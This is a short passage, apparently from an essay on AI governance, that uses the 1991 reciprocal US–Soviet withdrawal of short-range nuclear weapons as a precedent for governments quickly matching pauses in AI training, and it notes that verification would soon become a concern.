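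Leaders can move even faster if each acts expecting the other to follow. On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Together they took thousands of warheads out of the field without a treaty or a vote in either legislature. Neither side inspected the other, and American officials later doubted that Russia had done everything it promised. Two governments could begin matching pauses in AI training just as quickly, but each would soon want to know what was running in the other's data centres.
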